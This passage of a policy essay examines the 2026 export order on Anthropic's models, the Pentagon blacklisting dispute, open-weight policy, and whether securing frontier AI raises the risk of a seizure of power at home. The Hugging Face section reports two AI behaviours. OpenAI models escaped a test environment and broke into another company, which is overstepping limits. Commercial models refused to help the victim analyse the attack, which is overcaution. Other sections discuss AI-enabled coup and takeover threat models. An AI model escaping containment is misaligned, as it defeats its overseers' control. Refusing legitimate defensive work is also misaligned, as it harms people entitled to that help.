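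### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

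Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, examines the letter's two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to stop exports to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever supported a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

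A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. The weights stayed on its servers while users sent questions and received answers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

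The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department itself has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

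The government could answer that rivals use a model's outputs for distillation, so enough access amounts to a partial copy. The Harvard essay responds that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer might contain such information, such as how to build a hacking tool. That could justify controls on some answers. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which answers were of concern.

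An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer an order for the court to block.

Whether answering a prompt counts as an export still matters for how much power the executive has. If it does, an official can bar foreigners from using any American model by sending a private letter. If it doesn't, the government would need a different law, probably a new one from Congress.

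### What Congress learned

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology to control.

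Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and insisted that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

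Democrats at the hearing objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the Bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which companies can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get it early. When a Democratic member asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best products for 18 days, other companies will not feel entirely free to decline.

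One developer was already complying. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, the company released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step.

### What happened to allies

The order treated close allies and hostile states alike. *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) complained that it cut off users in London, Tokyo and Berlin along with those in countries the United States regards as threats. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts. They couldn't avoid the order by renting the model through a different cloud company, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic, whichever platform delivered the model.

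Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode proves the United States can revoke other countries' access to frontier AI. This risk was theoretical before June, but every foreign government now knows that an American official can end its access by letter, without published criteria. President Macron of France publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

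The government can also restore access selectively. On 26 June it cleared a set of American organisations, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that a country might have to accept conditions to keep its access. They cite the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to limit its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

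No such bargaining took place in June. The government asked nothing of its allies, and they lost access mainly because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The episode therefore shows that the United States has this power over other countries, but gives little evidence of whether it wants to use that power for dominance.

Using the power may also weaken it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS. The United States could deny GPS to others in a crisis, and that possibility alone helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Two days after the June order, Kohli (2026) drew a similar conclusion for India in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier AI, though, so many would probably turn to Chinese open-weight models.

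### Anthropic's own list

Two months before the export order, Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model so good at hacking that no existing safeguards would be enough for a public release. It gave access to a limited set of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public got a version, Fable 5, less than three months later.

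Giving a model first to the people who maintain important software made sense, because they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. But Anthropic decided who counted as a defender. A bank or hospital outside the programme had to rely on others to find flaws in its software, and it had no public criteria to consult or body to appeal to. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that companies are becoming gatekeepers of strategically important technology, although their commercial interests don't always match the public's.

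Anthropic's partners include Amazon, a major investor in the company and a supplier of its computing power, and Google, a direct competitor in frontier AI. A company that wanted to use the programme mainly to favour its friends would probably have left Google out.

Anthropic soon had to share the choice of who could use its models. It released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, and by late June its partners needed to be on Lutnick's list. Restricting a dangerous model had at first given Anthropic more power over its customers, but within three months officials held much of that power. The small group of approved users still had abilities that other organisations lacked.

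### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer limits on a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since 2025. Its terms permitted offensive hacking and some intelligence collection but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

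These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Still, both prohibited uses would help a leader who wanted to seize power at home.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

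On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, Hegseth might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

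Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
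|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost by two votes to one |
| Was there a real security risk? | No reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
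| Constitution | Unlawful retaliation for criticism, and no chance to respond beforehand | No violation |

In California, Judge Lin found that a four-page memo contained the government's entire justification. The government had claimed in the memo that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but later conceded that this was untrue. The remaining justification was that officials did not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had continued to seek a contract with Anthropic right after blacklisting it.

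The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that Claude's continued use presented a national security risk within the meaning of the 2018 act. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

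On 13 October Anthropic petitioned all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

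The Pentagon has a serious argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president, so power would also be concentrated if a company could decide which lawful operations the army may carry out.

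This argument justifies choosing another supplier, but not telling defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier.

### Who gained?

The executive gained the most. In June it showed that it could cut off worldwide access to a commercial model, and it then chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back first. In the Pentagon dispute it showed that a company that refused its terms could lose far more than one contract. Anthropic gained influence from Glasswing but lost control of its own releases within months. Favoured customers gained time to repair their systems, and approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days before anyone else.

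The June order also left the models with Anthropic, whose American employees could presumably keep using them while nobody outside the company could. The restriction on foreign employees reduced the number of insiders with access, as stricter security rules would. Rozenshtein points out that some of the excluded researchers may have been the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

Competition among AI companies had mixed effects. When Fable 5 was shut down, customers could turn to OpenAI or to older Claude models, so the shutdown did limited damage. But competition also made it easier for the Pentagon to get around Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If several companies build equally good models, no single company can dictate terms to the government or restrain it by refusing. A refusal would restrain the government much more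 if all the leading companies shared it, or if Congress made it law.

### How well did the checks work?

Nobody in these cases took or kept office unlawfully, escaped removal, or used AI against political opponents. Lutnick acted under a law Congress had passed, even if the order went beyond it. Anthropic limited a dangerous product and then released a safer version. The retaliation Lin found comes closest to an illegitimate use of power, and Anthropic could challenge it publicly and win in court.

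The June order can also be read as reassuring. The government reversed it in 18 days, a customer sued, members of both parties demanded explanations, and rival companies continued to sell comparable models. A government determined to control AI would probably not have given up so quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the episode might be an aberration, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Kessler's warning to other companies supports their argument.

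The reversal is limited evidence about courts and Congress, because neither ended the order. Anthropic recovered its models by negotiating with the department that had restricted them. Commercial pressure probably helped, since, as Rozenshtein notes, a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. That pressure existed because Fable 5 was a public product with a huge number of users. If officials and a company restricted an unreleased model, no customers would lose anything they knew about, and there might be nobody to bring a lawsuit.

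Courts also move slowly compared with AI development. The Pentagon case began in March and was still open in late November. During that time, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, then began selling a version of similar ability less than three months later.

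## Would weaker security or open weights spread power?

If secure weights keep power in a few hands, stolen or published weights might spread it, depending on who ends up with the model. Power can spread between states when more governments have comparable AI, and within a state when courts, legislatures, businesses and citizens have AI comparable to what the executive and the leading developers use.

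Theft spreads AI only between states. Few governments can both break into a well-guarded company and run the model they steal, and one that succeeds will want to keep it to itself. Open release spreads AI within states as well as between them, but also makes it available to people who would misuse it.

| | A foreign state steals the model | The developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | The thief gains | All with enough chips gain |
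| Courts, legislators, journalists and businesses at home | No gain | Those with enough chips and skill gain |
| The home government | No gain | Gains a copy that no company can restrict |
| Criminals | No gain, unless the thief passes it on | Those who can run or rent it gain |

Theft could even concentrate power further at home, because a serious theft would give the government a good reason to control the companies more closely and let fewer people have access to the models.

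Open release removes one check on the home government. The Pentagon needed a contract to use Claude, so Anthropic could refuse to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans. An open-weight model requires no such contract. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes this point about gpt-oss, two models that OpenAI published in August 2025. The government can run them on isolated, classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. But six months later the Pentagon was still pressing Anthropic for better terms, so it evidently didn't regard the gpt-oss models as a full replacement for Claude.

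### Would a foreign rival restrain a power grab?

A rival with equal AI would limit what the leading state can do abroad. In both Davidson's and Sytsma's models, the leader cannot keep widening its lead over the rest of the world if others copy its technology fast enough.

A foreign government would find it much harder to restrain a president or chief executive at home. It could threaten war, but governments rarely risk war to protect another country's constitution. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal but did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968. A rival could also publish evidence of a plot, or of a hidden loyalty in an American model, but many Americans would dismiss an accusation from Beijing as propaganda. Beijing might also prefer to blackmail the plotters or help them in return for concessions.

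A strong rival also gives people in power an excuse for secrecy and emergency measures. Kokotajlo expects fear of China to unite the White House and a leading company against whistleblowers, and that fear would grow if China had an equally capable model.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought argue that a coup would be easier if a single American project had no Western rivals. Those rivals could sell comparable AI to Americans, testify before Congress and inspect a suspicious model, while a Chinese ministry could do very little of this.

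If an authoritarian government steals a model, its own population might lose most, because the government can remove the model's refusals and use it for surveillance at home. Two governments would then have unrestricted AI instead of one, and neither country's citizens would be any freer.

### Does better security make countries race harder?

A less obvious argument for weak security is that it might slow the race to build advanced AI. A country has less reason to race if its rivals will steal whatever it builds.

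Suppose two countries are racing. Leading alone is worth W to a country, trailing is worth L, and s is the chance that a lead survives theft. If theft ends the lead, both countries have the model, which is worth E to each. Finishing first is then worth sW + (1 − s)E, and finishing second is worth sL + (1 − s)E. The terms with E cancel, so the incentive to win is

s(W − L)

Suppose W is 10 and L is −10. If security is poor everywhere and s is 0.3, the incentive is 6. If both countries improve their security until s is 0.9, it rises to 18. If only one of them does, and E is zero, it rises from 6 to 12 for both, because the secure country has more to gain by winning and the other has more to lose by coming second.

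*Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, only a philanthropist would pay to train one. It also argues that the incentive to race would be huge if models couldn't be stolen, because the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else. The author was puzzled that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though foreign states could almost certainly steal its models.

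This may be because theft by a state costs a company little revenue. A foreign army can use a stolen model in secret, but a foreign company would have trouble openly selling it to American banks. The formula therefore probably describes governments better than investors. It also leaves out misuse, and the post's author accepts that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger case for security.

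The result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If the leader promised to share the benefits and its rivals believed it, so that trailing was worth 5 instead of −10, the incentive under strong security would be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 6 under weak security. A country could therefore secure its weights without making the race fiercer.

### When does a lead let the leader slow down?

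Hadshar and Davidson think a larger American lead would reduce racing, because the United States could spend part of it on safety and still finish first. Poor security makes the lead less useful, since the country must allow for the chance that China steals the model. A 12-month lead with a 30% chance of surviving theft averages 3.6 months. With a 90% chance, it averages 10.8 months. A government that wanted six months for safety work could take them only with the better security.

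In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) applies this reasoning to today's companies. In July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, and a state's hackers could presumably do more. Harjas fears that China will steal an AI system that does AI research better than people can. American companies would then have no lead left to give them time for safety work, just when they needed it most.

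Better security can make winning both more valuable and easier, and which effect matters more depends mainly on the size of the lead. If the leader is a year ahead, better security gives it enough time to slow down. If it is only a month ahead, even perfect security leaves no room for six months of safety work, yet still triples the incentive in the example above. Better security should therefore reduce the pressure to race when one country is clearly winning and increase it when the race is close.

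Published Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The current American lead is too short to cover a delay that long, so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei combined the proposal with continued export controls and an attempt to coordinate with China.

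In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic because of the American advantage in computing power, which the paper puts at about nine to one. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, since chips can then run AI researchers and workers. Stealing model weights would not remove it, because the thief would still have far fewer chips. Denying rivals chips may therefore give the leader more freedom to slow down than securing weights does, as long as the chip controls hold.

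The leader also has to choose to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that centralises AI development to beat China may find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead.

China's response matters as well. According to the blog Noahpinion, China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow down if it would remain in second place permanently. Both could be right, because a country that expects to lose a race has a reason to negotiate, but not to sign away its chance of catching up. In terms of the formula, an agreement would have to raise L, and secure weights alone lower it.

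### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Almost nobody in government or industry advocates weak security as a way to spread power, but open release has many powerful supporters, who organised in July 2026.

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the model was close enough to the American frontier to alarm Washington. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions (Fortune, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories by early August. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

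The companies argued that open weights create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". In their view, relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology with a few suppliers and create single points of failure, and outsiders might not notice when such a model failed. They also argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and adapt themselves. The companies described distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for its abuse. They admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

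The claim about competition is convincing for the businesses that build on AI, since a company with its own copy of a model keeps it even if the supplier changes its mind. But the copy still has to run on someone's chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all signed, rent out much of the world's computing power. Open weights may therefore shift power from the companies that train models to those that host them.

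Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition, but it would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Nor would it stop an authoritarian government from training a model in secret for its own army and police, which worries Amodei more. Amodei proposed three other measures:

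- Chips: Stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and crack down on smuggling.
- Distillation: Deter large-scale copying, which Amodei thinks brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Testing: Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and increase competition, at least for some uses. They disagreed mainly about whether open weights would help defenders keep up with attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if everything went well. The letter's claim is more plausible for software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so it cannot support open release of every capable model.

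Mandatory testing might effectively ban the most capable open models, because anyone can train away their safeguards. Amodei would let test results determine whether such models can be released, and mentioned research that might make open models safer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander found Anthropic's position ambiguous. The company supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

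### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides could cite an incident from the same month. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with commercial frontier models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

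The refusals were meant to stop attackers, but they obstructed the victim, Hugging Face. It could finish the work only because it had a model it could use without anyone's permission. An open model can help an attacker in the same way. Commey (2026) also cautions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody ran a controlled comparison, and that nothing in the incident suggests publicly releasing the weights would have prevented it.

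### Who stood to gain?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) attributes the dispute largely to how each company makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, so cheap open alternatives threatened their profits. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business.

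These interests explain only some of what happened. OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell closed models. Amodei opposed a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from its cheapest competitors. On the other hand, limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's products from imitation. Limits on chip sales would reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

Commey points out that commercial interest can lead a closed developer to restrict a model more than is good for society, because the developer keeps the revenue while others go without the model's help in defending themselves. It can also lead an open developer to release too much, because the developer gains users while others suffer the misuse.

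The signatories got most of what they wanted. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that by 5 August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary reviews. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

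### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Commey's paper gives a way to reason about who gains when a developer publishes a model. If the developer withholds it, each group tries to steal, distill, buy or build a substitute. A group that obtains one at a constant rate of λ per year has an e^(−λt) chance of still lacking one after t years. If the model is equally useful to all groups, this chance also measures how much open release would add to a group's expected ability then.

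Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as states, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The rate may be close to zero for opportunistic criminals.

| Group | Chance of having no substitute after one year |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% |
| Opportunistic criminals | Nearly 100% |

At these rates, the foreign state that security is meant to stop gains least from open release, defenders gain more, and petty criminals gain most. By the same reasoning, a court or newspaper that wants to check on its own government would also gain more than the foreign state, because it is even less likely than a software company to steal or distil a model.

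In the extreme case, where a hostile state has already stolen an equally good model, keeping the original closed does not weaken that state but still denies the model to domestic defenders. Withholding it makes sense only if the misuse and lasting harm this prevents outweigh what the defenders lose.

Commey calculated which policy did best under each of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards did best in 44% of them, because the safeguards deter casual criminals even though experts can remove them. A head start for selected defenders followed by open release did best in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. These figures depend on the assumptions sampled. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32%, almost as often as safeguarded open weights.

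One assumption in Commey's model is the harm from a disaster within a closed system, such as political capture or a break-in at the provider. The share won by controlled access fell from 26% in the lowest quarter of the range for this harm to 13% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes had about the same effect. Someone who takes the danger of power grabs seriously should therefore be more favourable to open release than someone who thinks only about foreign hackers. But the model can't show how large the danger is, because its values are not estimated from data.

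### What would restrictions do to poorer countries?

Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and many cannot run one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, and 30 of those had the graphics chips that AI needs. An organisation elsewhere has to send its data abroad or run a small open model on ordinary servers.

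Gomes argues that restricting open weights would deepen this inequality. Some users would turn to unofficial channels, and others would depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western rules. Regulators would see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might not shrink.

The part about dependence is persuasive after the June export order, because nobody can switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines. Gomes's evidence that restrictions drive people underground is weaker. It includes a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. How office workers treat company rules is weak evidence of how governments or criminals would respond to a ban on publishing weights.

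The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes argues that falling prices don't solve the problem, because a country that gets cheap access through a foreign company still depends on that company, and because running a model is much cheaper than learning to train one.

Open weights only partly reduce the inequality. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, whereas the larger of the two gpt-oss models needs one. Organisations in poor countries will often have to use small models, which are further behind the frontier than the best open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that openly releasing models too weak to be dangerous may do more good than harm, depending on how much risk decision-makers accept. For stronger models, Gomes concedes that the potential of open weights to reduce inequality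 can't be separated from their risks.

### How much does a model that is months behind help?

Alexander thinks open weights are the only way for people to truly own an AI instead of using it on a company's terms, and that this might make the difference between being free farmers and "corporate serfs". But even the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, so they reduce exclusive access to AI but don't end it. The leading developers and their government still have sole access to any abilities that appeared in those months, and to the abilities of unreleased models.

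How much that matters depends on the task. A model good enough to search public contracts for fraud stays good enough when a better one appears, so a legislature or newspaper could use an older model for such work even if the executive had a newer one. Hugging Face's investigation shows that an older model can also help against more advanced AI. GLM-5.2 was already months behind the best released models when it helped to reconstruct an attack led by a model that OpenAI had never released.

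An older model is much less useful in a direct contest with a better one. Defending a network may require finding a flaw before the better model exploits it. Kimi K3's failure on the browser flaws in July shows how far behind an open model can be at such work. A government with the better model might break into its opponents' systems even if they had the best open model.

The executive and its suppliers could also run far more copies of a model than outsiders could. A newspaper that can't afford 64 chips could rent them, but it would then depend on a cloud company that officials can pressure. Alexander adds that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve it the way a frontier company does, so they tend to stay behind.

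Open weights would do the least to limit concentration of power in the scenario that most worries Forethought, in which a small group secretly automates AI research. If open models were a few months behind the group's models, the difference in ability would be much larger than the same lag would otherwise produce. Open weights also wouldn't affect whom military robots obey.

Finally, open weights may not stay available. The best ones come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. Alexander is neutral about a ban on open weights now, but expects the American government to impose one after the first serious attack that uses an open model. The public would then lose its best independent AI during an emergency, when the executive branch would still have its own models and might be claiming new powers.

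## Is the foreign danger worth the added danger at home?

Strict security for frontier AI makes it harder for a foreign government to abuse the best models, but it can also make an illegitimate seizure of power at home more likely. Most people who want the United States to keep a protected lead acknowledge both effects and think the protection against foreign abuse matters more. Some critics are more concerned about the risk at home, and others think the race for a lead is itself the greater danger.

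### The case for a lead

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made an influential early case for having a lead in AI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to compress decades of military progress into a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. A dictator with such a lead could also replace soldiers and police, who might rebel, with machines that never would, so the dictatorship might never end.

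Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, ranks those who might use AI to seize or keep power, starting with the most worrying:

1. The Chinese Communist Party is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with strong AI need it to defend themselves. But AI needs so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on the population.
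3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres could seize them and run powerful models, though they couldn't advance the frontier.
4. AI companies have the models and can influence huge numbers of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls the last entry awkward to write. Someone without a stake in an AI company might rank the companies higher.

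Amodei's essay compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". That exception rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei also wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, so even a prominent supporter of an American lead doesn't consider that lead safe in itself.

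Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, several times the present one. The paper predicts that the countries that build the best AI will shape the rules for its use. It also argues that a close race would push companies to skip safety measures, and that Chinese developers are already less careful. In 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers published any safety test results. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

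The paper describes one future in which democracies have a large lead and another in which China is roughly level with them. No American leader uses AI against Americans in either future. The paper therefore recommends a much longer lead without weighing that danger, which Anthropic's own chief executive ranks second.

### A break-even test

Suppose that securing AI lowers the chance of serious foreign abuse by a, and raises the chance of an illegitimate seizure of power at home by b. Let F be the harm from foreign abuse and D the harm from a seizure at home. Securing AI is then worthwhile if

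a × F > b × D

If securing frontier AI lowers the chance of foreign abuse by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a seizure of power at home by 1 point, the trade breaks even when the domestic harm is four times the foreign harm. It is worth making for someone who thinks a seizure at home would be twice as bad as foreign abuse, but not for someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad. The break-even point changes a lot under different assumptions.

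| Assumption | a (points) | b (points) | Break-even domestic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 1 | 4 times the foreign harm |
| Strong laws against abuse at home | 4 | 0.5 | 8 times |
| Security prevents less foreign abuse than supporters expect | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| Secrecy and a single project make a seizure much easier | 4 | 4 | Equal to it |

All these numbers are invented, and no source has a measured value for either a or b.

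The decision depends on how much security changes each danger, so a ranking of dangers like Amodei's can't settle it. The Chinese government may use AI to repress its own people whatever the United States does, and Amodei thinks this may be the default outcome there. A model some months behind the frontier is probably good enough to read people's messages, so securing model weights would prevent little of this abuse. Denying China chips would prevent more, since watching a whole population takes a lot of computing power. But much of the benefit of security has to come from preventing harm outside China, such as conquest, coercion and hacking.

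### A seizure at home inherits the lead

A longer lead makes a seizure of power at home worse, but the test treats the two harms as fixed. Whoever takes over the leading state also gets its models, its chips and its advantage over every other country. A dictator needs no lead to mistreat citizens at home, but one with a long lead might also dominate other countries.

The next example keeps the changes in the two chances at 4 points and 1 point, but lets the lead affect the domestic harm. The harms are in arbitrary units.

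| | Short lead | Long lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious foreign abuse | 10% | 6% |
| Harm if it happens | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a seizure at home | 2% | 3% |
| Harm if it happens | 50 | 150 |
| Expected foreign harm | 10 | 6 |
| Expected domestic harm | 1 | 4.5 |
| Total expected harm | 11 | 10.5 |

The long lead looks clearly worthwhile on the simple test, because 150 is far below the break-even point of 400. The test gives a net benefit of 2.5 units, but the table gives only 0.5, because the test leaves out the way a longer lead worsens seizures that would have happened anyway. If the long lead raised the chance of a seizure from 3% to 4%, total harm would increase from 11.5 to 12, and the lead would do more harm than good.

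A similar correction can favour security. A foreign government that still abuses AI can do less damage outside its borders if it is far behind. If that lowered the foreign harm from 100 to 80, the total with a long lead would be 9.3 instead of 10.5.

A longer lead also makes control of the state more valuable, which could raise the chance that someone seizes it. Aschenbrenner expects that almost anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the people who wrote their constitution.

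Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, suggests that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Anyone who captured that project would rule other countries as well as their own. Forethought can't say how likely this is, but considers it plausible enough to affect who should run such a project. It would rather have several democratic governments in charge than one, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

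### How bad would it be if China caught up?

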